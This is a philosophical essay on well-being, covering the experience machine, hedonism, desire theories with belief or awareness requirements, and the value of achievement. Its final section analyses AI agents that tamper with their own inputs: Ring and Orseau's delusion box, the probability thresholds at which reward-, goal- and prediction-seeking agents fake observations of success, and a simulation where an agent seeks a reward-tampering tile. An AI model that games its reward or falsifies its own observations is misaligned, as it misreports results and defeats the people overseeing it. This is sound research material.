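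Philosophical training does not seem to make people much better at answering these questions. Guido Löhr (2018) found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality resisted the scenario's stipulations or imagined things it did not include, compared with 39% of the laypeople who chose it. One philosopher's reason was that a girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople across versions of the scenario.

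These results seriously weaken the argument from people's refusal to plug into the experience machine. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes hedonists who use them to deny that most people share Nozick's intuition. The results don't show that hedonism is true, since people may be biased and still be right that reality is good for them. Bramble argues that Nozick can concede that fear and habit influence the choice, because one can still ask directly whether plugging in would be best for someone.

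Kagan's businessman avoids the problem of choice, and so does a case that Hawkins adapts from the philosopher Roger Crisp. Molly lives happily in the real world until she is 100. Scientists connect her twin, Polly, to a machine just after birth, and Polly has exactly the same experiences as Molly until she too dies content. No one has to give up a familiar life or worry that the machine will fail. Anyone who thinks that Molly's life was better for her than Polly's was for Polly must reject every mental-state theory.

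But intuitions about such pairs are less uniform than Nozick's argument needs. Bramble finds the claim that two lives that feel identical are equally good much more plausible than the claim that someone halfway through a real life would do best to plug in. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) suspect that moral judgments interfere with these intuitions, because the person in the real world contributes to other people's lives and the person in the machine does not. They would say that Molly's life may be better for the world without being better for her.

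### How hedonists explain the preference for reality

Even someone who cares about reality for its own sake may not benefit from it. Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-being*, imagines being offered an extremely happy and productive life that would also make others happier, on condition of leaving home, family and friends forever. Most people would refuse, although no machine or false belief is involved. Hawkins would refuse Nozick's machine because inside it she would never find out what happened to the people she loves. She thinks such knowledge is good for her, but admits she would want it even if it were not.

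Silverstein adds that people judge lives by several standards at once. A life on the machine may seem ugly or a waste of human abilities, and these may be real defects that don't make the life worse for the person who enjoys it. Nozick addresses moral duties to help others by stipulating that everyone else can plug in too, but no similar stipulation can make floating in a tank seem admirable.

Silverstein's main reply explains how people come to want contact with reality. When acting on a desire brings happiness, the desire grows stronger. A student may take up philosophy because it is enjoyable and eventually want to do it for its own sake, even when it is miserable. In the same way, people who keep track of what is really happening are usually happier, so they learn to care about the truth in itself. The experience machine breaks this connection, because a user who knew the truth would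 be no happier for it. On Silverstein's account, people may still object to the machine because they retain a desire for truth that was useful everywhere else.

Crisp gives an evolutionary explanation of why people reject the machine. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who cared about accomplishment for its own sake probably became better hunters, which earned them more food and higher status. Their descendants could find the machine repellent even if only pleasure is good for them.

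Both explanations plausibly account for what people want, but Bramble doubts that they fully explain what people believe about well-being. Wanting the truth for oneself is different from thinking that a stranger would be worse off without it, and neither Silverstein nor Crisp says how the desire produces the belief. Bramble doubts that he has these desires himself, yet he finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best. He also asks which intuitions about well-being would survive if explaining their origins were enough to discredit them. Evolution and learning surely also shaped people's conviction that pleasure is good for them, so a hedonist needs some reason to trust that conviction while dismissing the one about reality.

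### Pleasure adjusted for truth

Fred Feldman, another hedonist, offers a way to accept that plugging in would not be best. On his "truth-adjusted" hedonism, as Bramble summarises it, a pleasure's value depends partly on whether the person is pleased about something true, so pleasure in a real friendship adds more to a life than an otherwise identical pleasure in a friendship that does not exist.

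Suppose an operator is pleased that a valve is closed, and this pleasure would be worth 10 units if the valve were closed. If the valve is open, the pleasure might be worth only 2. At that rate, a life of false pleasures would need five times as much pleasure to match a life of true ones. If the discount is small, a machine that produces enough false pleasure could still provide the best life.

On this view, truth adds value only to pleasure. An operator who wrongly believes that the valve is open gets no pleasure from its being closed, so his success is worth nothing to him in itself. Kagan's businessman does take pleasure in his false belief that his family loves him, so he still gains something, though less than he thinks.

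This proposal requires giving up the idea that only experience matters. Two people whose lives feel exactly the same can differ in well-being because of facts neither can detect. Silverstein makes a similar complaint about Wendy Donner, who counts "authentic" pleasures as better in quality than the machine's hallucinatory ones. He thinks this avoids Nozick's objection only by abandoning what was distinctive about the theory Nozick attacked.

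### How much of a virtual life is false

Nozick set aside the question of whether the machine's experiences make up a real world of their own. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual worlds are real. On his view, a virtual tree is a real digital object made of data in a computer, and virtual events really happen. If he is right, someone living in a simulation may have many more true beliefs than Nozick assumes.

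How many of a person's beliefs in a simulation are false depends partly on how she came to be there. Chalmers argues in his earlier essay "The Matrix as Metaphysics" that someone who has always lived in a simulation uses words like "tree" for the digital objects around her, so she is right when she says there is a tree outside. Someone who enters as an adult and forgets doing so still means an ordinary tree, so she is wrong to say so. Polly would therefore be less deceived than Nozick's user, if her machine simulates a world and does not merely replay sensations.

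Chalmers also distinguishes ordinary virtual reality from Nozick's machine because people using virtual reality make choices as they go, whereas the machine's experiences are programmed in advance. They can also meet one another, and a friendship in a virtual world can be as real as one conducted by letter. Nozick considered a version of the machine in which everyone shares the same illusion and thought it less objectionable, but still objectionable.

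Polly may be right about her house and garden, but she is wrong about her husband if the figure she calls her husband has no mind and cannot love her. Kagan's businessman lives in the ordinary world, so Chalmers's view does not make any of his beliefs true. The view also does not turn success in one world into success in another. A robot in a simulator may really close a virtual valve, but that will not stop water running through a pipe in the building.

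### What a hedonist must say of false success

Hedonism is a theory of what benefits people, so a hedonist can agree that the businessman wanted his family to love him and did not get what he wanted. The hedonist denies only that this made his life worse for him, since he never found out and it never affected how he felt.

If his objective was pleasure, however, he achieved it. He wanted his family's love only as a means to pleasure, and he enjoyed his life without it. He was wrong about what caused his pleasure, but he did feel it. An agent with this objective is unlikely to think it has succeeded when it hasn't, because it is hard to see how people could seem to themselves to feel pleased without being pleased, though they can misjudge how much they enjoy their lives.

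Most people want things other than their own pleasure, and some of their pleasures depend on those wants. Nozick says the deceived artist takes pleasure in people's admiration because he thinks it is real and wants it to be. If he cared only about his own pleasure, believing that people admired his work would not please him in the same way.

A hedonist can also regret most false successes because of their consequences. An operator who wrongly believes that a valve is closed may have a pleasant evening and then find the basement flooded. Nozick and Kagan stipulate that the deceived person never learns the truth, but a real operator has no such guarantee and should check the valve. If the water drained harmlessly and nobody learned of it, the hedonist would have to say that the operator lost nothing.

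## Whether a fulfilled desire benefits someone who does not know of it

Hedonism implies that an operator who never learns that his valve is open has lost nothing. According to desire theories of well-being, by contrast, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, so an operator who wanted the valve closed has lost something even if he is content. But these theories also seem to imply that a person benefits whenever the world happens to match one of their desires, even if they never learn that it does. Some philosophers find this so implausible that they add an epistemic requirement, under which a fulfilled desire benefits a person only if that person believes, knows or is aware that it is fulfilled.

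Someone who thinks people benefit only from fulfilled desires they know about can still say that a desire for a closed valve is fulfilled if and only if the valve is closed. The dispute is about whether the closed valve makes the person who wanted it better off if they do not know it is closed.

### The stranger, the atoms and the smuggled manuscript

The simplest desire theory has no epistemic requirement. Derek Parfit called it the Unrestricted Desire-Fulfilment Theory:

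A person who desires that p benefits from this desire if and only if p is true.

*Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) explains why desire theories are attractive. Some people care more about truth, solitude or achievement than about pleasure, and it seems arrogant to tell someone who has everything they want that their life is poor because it lacks enjoyment. Desire theorists usually count only what people want for its own sake. If Heathwood turns on his CD player only to hear the Pixies, and it plays nothing, having it on does him no good.

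Parfit gave the best-known counterexample to the unrestricted theory in 1984. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger recovers. The theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. Shelly Kagan's counterexample is a lover of prime numbers who hopes that the total number of atoms in the universe is prime. Kagan thinks it absurd that the man's life goes better because the number happens to be prime.

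Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life, though he admitted that it may be unclear what this excludes. Mark Overvold proposed counting a desire only if its object logically could not occur unless the person existed at the time. This excludes the desires about the stranger and the atoms. But Barrett (2025) points out in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that Overvold's test still counts a person's desire to do their duty, even when doing it requires a great personal sacrifice.

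Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, objects that any such test will leave borderline cases and misses the real problem. He imagines an author under a repressive regime who works for years on a manuscript and wants above all for it to be published and read. A confidant smuggles it abroad and publishes it, and readers admire it, but the author never finds out. His desire is about his own life, yet Forrester thinks he does not benefit because he does not know that it is fulfilled. Forrester thinks Parfit does not benefit from the stranger's recovery for the same reason. If Parfit later heard the news, he would be relieved, and Forrester thinks he would then be better off, even though the desire is still not about his own life.

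Forrester concedes that intuition alone cannot settle the author's case. Many people will feel that the author got something that mattered to him, in a way that Parfit did not. Barrett also doubts that ignorance is the whole problem. Barrett thinks that even if Parfit had kept hoping for the stranger's recovery and heard of it at once, fulfilling that desire would not seem to make him better off. Parfit's relief might make him better off, but a hedonist can explain that benefit.

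Barrett's own solution is to count only what people desire for their own sake. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and her winning would benefit him only if he wanted it for his own. Parfit presumably wanted the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake. The author may well have wanted publication for his own sake, and Barrett leaves open whether he must also hear about it to benefit.

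James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, gives an example against an epistemic requirement. If someone cheats you out of an inheritance you never expected, you may be worse off without ever knowing it. A defender of the requirement can reply that the money would have bought things you would have known about and enjoyed. This explains the loss without supposing that an unknown fact can be bad for you in itself.

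### Three conditions for benefit

Suppose an operator wants the valve closed for its own sake, not just to keep the basement dry. On the unrestricted theory, he benefits if the valve is closed, whether or not he knows it. Heathwood's "subjective desire satisfactionism" requires only that he believes it is closed. Forrester requires him to be aware that it is closed, so the valve must in fact be closed.

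| Case | Fulfilment (unrestricted theory) | Belief (Heathwood) | Awareness (Forrester) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valve closed, operator believes it closed** | Benefits | Benefits | Benefits, if his belief amounts to awareness |
| **Valve open, operator believes it closed (false success)** | Does not benefit | Benefits | Does not benefit |
| **Valve closed, operator believes it open (unrecognised success)** | Benefits | Does not benefit | Does not benefit |
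| **Valve open, operator believes it open** | Does not benefit | Does not benefit | Does not benefit |

The last column is based on the assumption that being aware of a fulfilled desire is enough to benefit from it. Forrester argues only that awareness is necessary, and leaves open whether pointless or malicious desires should count at all.

Unrecognised success is better for a person than false success under the unrestricted theory, false success is better under Heathwood's, and neither is a benefit under Forrester's. In Heathwood's theory, believing that a desire is fulfilled has a value equal to the desire's strength, and believing that it is unfulfilled is equally bad. If the operator's desire has a strength of 10, a false success is worth 10 to him and an unrecognised success is worth −10. Someone who has no belief either way, like Parfit after he loses touch with the stranger, neither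 gains nor loses.

Someone can have a true belief that his desire is fulfilled without being aware that it is, as when a false success later becomes real. At noon the operator wrongly starts to believe that the valve is closed, and at 12:05 a technician closes it without telling him. If he keeps wanting it closed, he benefits from noon on Heathwood's theory and from 12:05 on the unrestricted theory. On Forrester's theory he does not benefit until he finds out properly, for example by inspecting the pipe at 12:30, even though his belief has been true for 25 minutes. If at noon he stopped wanting the valve closed because he thought the job was done, he never benefits on Forrester's theory, which requires the desire, its fulfilment and the awareness to exist at the same time.

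### Why belief might be enough

In his dissertation, *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Heathwood, 2005), Heathwood argues that what makes the stranger's recovery irrelevant to Parfit's well-being is that Parfit is unaware of it, not that it happens far away or to someone else. He grants that a theory requiring both truth and awareness, which L. W. Sumner had described, would handle this case. The example therefore gives no reason to drop the requirement of truth. Heathwood drops it because he finds mental-state theories more defensible in general, and because he thinks pleasure itself is a combination of desire and belief:

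A person is pleased that p if and only if they desire p for its own sake and believe that p.

If this is right, getting pleasure is the same thing as believing that one is getting what one wants, so the best desire theory is a form of hedonism. The belief can be false, as in Heathwood's example of Al Gore, who for a time was delighted about winning an election he had not won.

People sometimes get what they want, know it, and don't enjoy it. Heathwood once wanted Froot Loops, a cereal he had loved as a child, and hated the first bite. He replies that he stopped wanting the taste as soon as he had it, so he never wanted it and believed he was getting it at the same time. He also counts only desires and beliefs that a person consciously has in mind. Otherwise everyone's life would constantly be getting better, because everyone wants not to be hit by a meteor in the next three seconds and believes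 they won't be.

### The self-deception argument

Forrester objects that if belief is enough, the most efficient way to improve one's life will often be to fool oneself. On Heathwood's theory, someone who wants p should just come to believe that they have brought it about whenever that is easier than doing so. This is also safer, because people do not always learn that their desires have been fulfilled. On this theory, the oppressed author would do better to convince himself that his book is in print than to get it printed and hear nothing. Forrester calls the result "ersatz well-being". People who try to improve their lives are usually trying to change the world, not their own beliefs about it.

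Heathwood can soften the objection by distinguishing what is good in itself from what is good all things considered. In his example, a thirsty man drinks from a polluted river. Quenching his thirst is good in itself, but drinking is a mistake because it makes him ill. In the same way, an operator who talks himself into believing that the valve is closed may end up worse off overall when the basement floods. Heathwood also notes that giving people what they want is usually the best way to make them think they are getting it.

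This reply does not cover cases in which the deception never comes to light. For those, Heathwood accepts his theory's implication that a person in an experience machine, or a businessman whose family only pretends to love him, can have a high level of welfare. Like Silverstein, he thinks that we judge such lives unfavourably because they score badly on other scales, such as dignity, virtue and achievement. For anyone who disagrees, he suggests an adjustment for truth like Feldman's, though his theory would then no longer be a mental-state theory.

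Forrester's objection therefore shows a drawback of Heathwood's theory without refuting it. Many people are drawn to desire theories because they want actual friends and books in print to matter. Anyone who holds that only the belief in having them counts must explain the conviction that the real things matter as a judgment about something other than well-being.

### All desires fulfilled, and none believed to be

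Forrester argues against the unrestricted theory with the opposite kind of case. Ann and Beth are twins with exactly the same desires, and both want their town's park refurbished. The work is under way, but only Ann is aware of it. Forrester thinks Ann is better off than Beth, and that only an awareness requirement can explain why.

To make the point more vivid, he describes two extreme cases:

1. All of a person's desires are fulfilled, but the person believes that every one of them is unfulfilled.
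2. None of a person's desires are fulfilled, but the person believes that every one of them is fulfilled.

The person in the first case is miserable every day, yet the unrestricted theory implies their life could hardly be better. Forrester finds this incredible because he thinks nobody can be perfectly well off while believing they are very badly off. The second case resembles life in the experience machine, where he thinks people are not well off because they lack what they want. He concludes that neither person is well off, since well-being requires both the right facts and awareness of them.

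These cases support the awareness requirement less strongly than Forrester suggests. Someone who thinks pleasure and fulfilled desires are both good for people can say Ann is better off because she enjoys the news. The first extreme case may not be possible as he describes it, because a miserable person usually wants not to be miserable, and that desire really is unfulfilled.

Another explanation is that people who want something generally also want to know whether they have it. In that case Beth has an unfulfilled desire that Ann does not have, and the unrestricted theory can rank Ann higher without any epistemic requirement. Forrester attributes this proposal to Yu (2022) and tests it on two copies of Parfit, each of whom hopes that the number of atoms in his own universe is prime. It is prime in only one of the universes, and neither man ever finds out. If the desire for a prime number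 has a strength of 10 and the desire to know has a strength of 1, their totals are:

Number is prime: 10 − 1 = 9

Number is not prime: −10 − 1 = −11

The proposal still implies that one man is much better off than the other because of a fact that neither will ever learn. Making the desire to know much stronger would reduce the proportional difference between their totals, but Forrester doubts that people usually want to know that something is true more than they want it to be true. He also imagines a dog that wants its owner home while the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know that its owner is home, yet it seems to benefit only when it finds out. A hedonist can again explain this by the dog's pleasure.

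Forrester's final argument is that if knowing that a desire is fulfilled adds nothing to the benefit, a person should accept a dollar to forget that all their desires are fulfilled. Hardly anyone would take the deal. But knowledge has other uses, and forgetting would be distressing, so the refusal does not show that fulfilled desires are worthless to people who are unaware of them.

### From true belief to knowledge, and from knowledge to awareness

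A simpler way to combine the two requirements is to say that people benefit when they correctly believe that a desire is fulfilled. Forrester rejects this with a second version of the self-deception argument. Most people have some fulfilled desires that they do not know about. If true belief were enough, they could benefit from all of these at once by irrationally convincing themselves that everything they want is the case. Some of the new beliefs would happen to be true, but Forrester does not think that people can improve their lives this way. He concludes that the fulfilled desire must be connected to the belief in the way that makes the belief knowledge.

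On this theory, then, an operator does not benefit from the valve being closed if she believes it is closed only because a rusted sensor always reads "closed". Forrester argues that such a belief is too unreliable to secure a person's well-being. He admits that he can defend the importance of reliability only by analogy, for example with the view that health is good for people because it lets them satisfy their desires. The analogy is not very persuasive here, because an insecure benefit, such as a temporary job, is still a benefit while it lasts.

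Forrester uses "awareness" to mean knowledge that a person experiences consciously. He grants that advanced computers and philosophical zombies (imaginary beings that behave like people but have no experiences) could perhaps know things. But because they are not conscious, in his view they are not aware of anything and cannot be better or worse off, even if they can form desires. He requires awareness rather than mere knowledge partly because he finds this result intuitive. Someone who thinks an unconscious computer could have well-being will see the result as an objection to the requirement.

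The claim is only about benefit. If an unconscious robot can want a valve closed, closing the valve fulfils its desire, whether or not this benefits the robot.

People can also be aware of a fact without recognising it as what they wanted. In Forrester's example, Lois Lane wants to kiss Superman and equally wants not to kiss Clark Kent, who is the same man. When she kisses him in costume, she is aware that she has kissed Superman but not that she has kissed Kent. Forrester says that her well-being falls when she learns the truth. He therefore requires a person to be aware of the fact under the same description they desired it under. Under this requirement, an operator who wants valve 12 closed and sees that the valve by the boiler is closed does not yet benefit if he does not know that it is valve 12.

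### Whether desire theories escape the experience machine

Many philosophers think the experience machine is a problem for hedonism but not for desire theories. Someone who wants to write a great novel and have real friends gets neither in the machine. The unrestricted theory and Forrester's can therefore explain why plugging in would be bad for her, but Heathwood's cannot, because the machine makes her believe she has both. Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is a serious one for desire theories too. Bramble also questions the conventional view.

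Lowe and Stenberg raise two objections, one of which closely resembles the usual experience machine objection to hedonism. An objection of that kind must involve a person whose desires the machine actually fulfils. Suppose someone wants only to have certain experiences, such as the feeling of writing a great novel. The machine gives her these experiences and she is aware of having them, so her desires are fulfilled and she knows it. Anyone who thinks she is still missing something good has to reject desire-fulfilment theories, with or without an awareness requirement, along with hedonism. Few people have only such desires, but a theory of well-being should apply to those who do.

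In their other objection, they ask whether someone who accepts a desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in. A person who now wants real friends may be able to change what she wants. The machine could fulfil a desire for blissful experiences much more reliably than the world fulfils a desire for friendship. If fulfilled desires are what make a life go well, she seems to have a reason to replace her desire for friendship with a desire for blissful experiences.

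Lowe and Stenberg's thesis is conditional, and the survey evidence gives some reason to doubt that the experience machine is as serious a problem for hedonism as Nozick thought. Both of their objections rely on the machine. But the worry behind the second is that a desire theory can favour replacing one's desires with ones that are easier to fulfil, and this worry also arises without a machine or any deception.

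### The desire machine

In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester imagines neurosurgery that makes a person want everything that actually happens, whereas the experience machine simulates a world that matches the user's desires. After the surgery, the patient sees the world accurately and finds everything as they want it. They lose any motivation to change things and sink into lethargy.

The patient satisfies all three conditions for benefit. Their desires are fulfilled, they believe this, and they are aware of it. Hedonism also implies that the operation is good for them, since they are pleased about everything. Forrester thinks it is plainly bad for them, but no epistemic requirement can explain why, because the patient isn't wrong about anything.

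Heathwood's dissertation contains a milder version of the case. A billionaire offers to move you to a city you dislike, with a career that bores you and friends you would not choose, and to give you a pill that gradually makes you want all of it. You would have more fulfilled desires than you do now, so a simple desire theory implies that you would be better off accepting, though most people who are reasonably attached to their lives would not consider it.

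Desire theorists could try to rule out such changes by judging them according to the desires a person has beforehand. But people who stop wanting something are less likely to bring it about, so almost every change of desire would count as a mistake, including giving up a childhood wish to be an astronaut. Judging changes by the desires a person has afterwards avoids this problem. It justifies taking up woodworking instead of longing to go to Mars, because woodworking is easier to achieve. But the easiest desires to fulfil are those for things that are already the case, so the same reasoning would justify using the desire machine.

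Another reply is that people should change their desires only gradually and in ways that make them more coherent, which the operation would not do. Forrester answers that coherence is too easy to achieve, since someone with no desires is perfectly coherent. He adds that the requirement rules out too much, because his adult desires do not coherently extend the ones he had at five. Even if the reply showed that nobody should enter the machine, it would not show that people who did would have less well-being afterwards.

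Forrester's solution is that desires, like beliefs and fears, can fit their objects or fail to. Fear fits something that can harm you, and desire fits something that is good from your perspective. He proposes that a fulfilled desire contributes more to well-being the more fitting it is:

well-being = sum of (strength × fittingness) over all fulfilled desires

The operation makes the patient want every injustice in the world, and such desires fit their objects badly. But whether it leaves the patient worse off depends on the number, strength and fittingness of the fulfilled desires. Suppose an ordinary life contains 6 fulfilled desires with a strength of 1 and an average fittingness of 0.8, for a total of 4.8. A patient with 20 fulfilled desires of the same strength and an average fittingness of 0.2 has a total of only 4, but one with 30 has a total of 6. Truth-adjusted hedonism has the same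 difficulty with a machine that produces enough false pleasure. The desire machine could be excluded altogether only if very unfitting desires counted for nothing or counted against the person.

The proposal also abandons the idea that a person's own desires settle what is good for them, a drawback Forrester accepts. He adds that what is fitting to want can still vary between individuals. For example, dog food is fitting for his dog to want but not for him.

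The desire machine also shows that a person's new desire can be fulfilled without the earlier one having been fulfilled. Suppose the operator wanted the valve closed, and the operation makes him want it open, as it already is. His new desire is fulfilled and he knows it, but his original desire was not. He doesn't mistakenly believe that he closed the valve, as he would in a false success, but the valve is open in both cases.

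### Whether achieving a goal is good in itself

Desire theories treat an outcome the same way whether or not the person worked for it. Keller (2004) considers goals instead, and argues that achieving a goal makes a person better off in one respect, even if the goal is irrational, immoral or self-destructive. The person may still be better off overall if they fail, as when the goal is to eat a bowlful of gravel. Keller contrasts his position with an instrumental view, which a hedonist might hold, that achieving a goal is good for people only if what they achieve would be good for them anyway.

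Portmore (2007) explains in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* that, on such views, a person has a goal only if they intend to bring something about through their own efforts, and they achieve it only if those efforts help to produce the result. Someone whose company goes bankrupt and who then inherits millions from an uncle gets the wealth they wanted, but as a windfall rather than an achievement.

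Keller holds that the more productive effort a person puts into an achievement, the more it benefits them. Portmore thinks the benefit depends on how much they sacrificed. He imagines Abe, who justifiably believes that his only chance of reaching some goal is to press a button once, and Bert, who justifiably believes that he must press one for an hour a day for a year. Bert seems to have more at stake, even if both want the goal equally. Carl must press twice as hard as Bert and suffers twice as many aches, so he has even more at stake.

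This account separates the cases that Forrester wanted to explain together. Parfit does nothing to cure the stranger, and nobody can make the number of atoms prime, so neither outcome is an achievement for the person who wanted it. The oppressed author worked for years and arranged for his manuscript to leave the country, and his efforts led to its publication. Portmore's definition does not require him to know this, so on Keller's view he is better off in one respect. The other two cases differ from his because they involve no achievement, not because of ignorance. If the confidant had lost the manuscript, the author would have achieved nothing and gained nothing in this respect, even if he believed that it was in print.

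Someone who believes that achievement is good for people can believe that other things are too. *The Elements of Well-Being* describes an objective list theory, which counts several things as good for people, including pleasure, knowledge of important matters and significant achievement. On this theory, the author has the achievement but lacks the pleasure and the knowledge. A letter telling him of the book's success would make him better off, even though he had already achieved his aim.

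## Agents that can rewrite their own observations

The writer of the smuggled manuscript never learned that he had succeeded. An agent that controls its own inputs can instead give itself evidence of a success that never happened. In 2011, Ring and Orseau worked out which kinds of ideal agent would do this.

### The delusion box

They based their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement-learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and initially gives simpler programs more probability. No computer could run it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent can expect more total reward on average across all those environments, weighted by their initial probabilities.

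*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that AIXI assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's rule for choosing actions. Ring and Orseau keep this assumption at first, but let the agent alter its inputs before it receives them.

After a history h, their agent considers every action a that it could take and every observation o that might follow. It calculates the value of each possibility with two equations:

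v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

v(h) = w × u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

Here ha is the history h followed by the action a, and ρ(o | ha) is the agent's probability of observing o next. The utility function u scores the history, and the weight w sets how much utility at that time counts. The first equation averages over the observations that might follow an action. The second adds the utility of the history so far to the value of the best next action. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

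These equations don't include the state of the valve, so a designer who wants the valve closed has to write a utility function that determines from the history whether it is closed.

Ring and Orseau then divide the environment into an inner environment, which contains things like the valve, and a delusion box, which stands between the inner environment and the agent. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent sends an action a, which has two parts: an ordinary action, such as turning the handle, and a program d for the box.
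2. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation oₑ.
3. The box runs the program on oₑ, and the agent receives the result, o = d(a, oₑ).

At first the program leaves every observation unchanged. The robot could replace it with one that always outputs "closed", which would have the same effect as taping over the sensor. The box stands for any way an agent could interfere with its own inputs. The agent does not initially know that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to think a box probably exists.

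### Four utility functions

They compare four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. They call the reward-seeking one the "reinforcement-learning agent".

| Agent | Utility of a history h | Weight on future utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward-seeking** | The latest reward, a number from 0 to 1 that arrives as part of the observation | Equal for a fixed number of steps |
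| **Goal-seeking** | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once, and otherwise 0 | Halves with every step |
| **Prediction-seeking** | 1 if it correctly predicted its latest observation, and otherwise 0 | Equal for a fixed number of steps |
| **Knowledge-seeking** | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total initial probability of all environments consistent with the history | Counts only one step, a fixed distance ahead |

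The knowledge-seeker's utility rises as its observations rule out environments, because ρ(h) then falls.

The reward-seeker and the goal-seeker have observation-based objectives because their utility depends only on what they observe. For the reward-seeker, the box works just as the wire in the brain did for Olds and Milner's rats. Hibbard regards the box as a natural way to extend wireheading to agents without a reward signal.

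### When the reward-seeker uses the box

The reward-seeker can program the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on P, the probability it assigns to a box existing, and r, the average reward per step it expects if a box exists but goes unused.

If the agent tries to use a box and there is one, it gets 1 per step. If there isn't one, it may get nothing, so its expected reward is at least P. If it never tries, it expects r in a world with a box. Ring and Orseau allow that it might get the full reward of 1 in a world without one, so its expected reward is at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once:

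P > Pr + (1 − P)

P > 1 / (2 − r)

Suppose someone keeps reopening the valve, so that an honest robot gets a reward only half the time. Then r = 0.5, and the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. A robot that thinks the box exists with probability 0.7 expects at least 0.7 per step from using it and at most 0.65 from leaving it alone. If an honest robot gets 0.9 per step instead, the threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, because the robot has less to gain from the box and so needs to be surer that it exists.

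These thresholds are upper limits, because the calculation assumes the worst outcome for trying to use the box and the best outcome for leaving it alone. If honest work would earn r whether or not a box exists, the robot should switch as soon as P exceeds r, which lowers the threshold in the first example from 0.67 to 0.5. The robot can also turn the handle and program the box in the same action. If a failed attempt doesn't reduce its reward, even a small chance that the box exists is reason enough to try.

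*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis that simulates small approximations of AIXI, demonstrates this behaviour. An agent explores a maze in search of a reward dispenser, but one tile lets it set every later reward to about ten quadrillion. The agent searches normally until the tile is within the six steps it plans ahead, then goes straight there. After that, every action is equally rewarding and it does nothing useful. A reward this large makes the outcome almost inevitable, whereas in Ring and Orseau's model tampering yields at most 1 per step.

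The agent also has to discover the box. Hibbard explains that exploration can bring P as close to 1 as the argument needs, but an agent may not explore that much. In another AIXIjs simulation, the agent starts nearly certain that the squares around it are traps, so it stays in its corner for the whole run and never discovers its mistake. A reward-seeker equally pessimistic about altering its inputs might never discover a box.

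### When the goal-seeker uses the box

The goal-seeker cares about speed, since a goal that it reaches one step later is worth half as much. Suppose the designer defines the goal as three "closed" reports in a row. An honest robot has to turn the handle for five steps before the reports begin, so it needs eight steps in all, and success is worth 2⁻⁸, or 1/256. A robot that programs the box to output "closed" needs only three steps, which makes success worth 2⁻³, or 1/8, if the box exists. It therefore uses the box once:

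P × 1/8 > 1/256

P > 1/32

In general, the threshold is 2^(m − n), where m is the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal and n is the number of actions needed without the box. Here m is 3 and n is 8, so the threshold is about 0.03. If n were 4, the threshold would be 1/2. If n were 3, the box would save no time and the robot would have no reason to use it.

The threshold is so low partly because this agent is extremely impatient. If a delay of one step reduced the value of success by only 1%, the same calculation would give a threshold of 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. Even then, a robot that was sure of the box would use it, because it values any time saved.

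The goal-seeker is easy to fool because its objective ignores its actions. The robot's history includes the program it sent to the box, so a utility function that used the whole history could exclude reports that the robot wrote itself. Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based reward can always prevent this kind of cheating if some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the designer can reward the agent only for following that policy. Their example agent, which collects diamonds, would get a reward only if it took one step up, one step to the right, and then stopped. But a designer who knew the right steps in advance could program them directly, so the result has little practical use.

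### Prediction and knowledge

The prediction-seeker uses the box because it can easily predict the output of a program it wrote. Ring and Orseau's argument relies on an earlier result that an ideal predictor makes roughly −log ρ(q) errors before it learns an environment q, where ρ(q) is the environment's initial probability. Each error rules out at least half of the environments still possible.

Suppose an agent initially assigns a combined probability of one in a thousand to all environments containing a delusion box, and one in a million to the true environment, which is one of them. The agent makes about 10 errors (the base-2 logarithm of a thousand) in learning that there is a box, and about 20 (the base-2 logarithm of a million) in learning exactly which environment it is in. Once it thinks a box is more likely than not, it can avoid the remaining errors by programming the box to output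 something predictable, such as an endless string of zeros.

The knowledge-seeker behaves differently, which follows from the same numbers. It wants to rule out as many environments as possible, but the output of its own program can at best show that a box exists, which would reduce the probability of the remaining environments to one in a thousand. Reducing it to one in a million requires looking at the inner environment, which the agent can't do while the box replaces its observations. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the box consistently, though it may experiment with it.

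Like the knowledge-seeker, the prediction-seeker takes its own actions into account. It predicts its next observation from its whole history, including the program it gave the box. Knowing the program makes its predictions more accurate, which gives it more reason to use the box. A utility function that takes actions into account therefore does not by itself explain why the knowledge-seeker avoids the box.

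Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems with proofs. The two thresholds follow by simple algebra from the assumption that the agent has found the box. The argument about the knowledge-seeker is less complete because it covers only a version of the agent that already knows its true environment. Ring and Orseau expect that a version still learning about its environment would behave similarly, but they do not prove it.

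### What the agents have achieved

The agents that use the box do as well as they can by their own utility functions. The reward-seeker gets the maximum reward at every step, the prediction-seeker stops making mistakes, and the goal-seeker reaches its goal sooner than it could without the box. These successes are real by that standard, because the robot's goal was to receive three "closed" reports and it did receive them.

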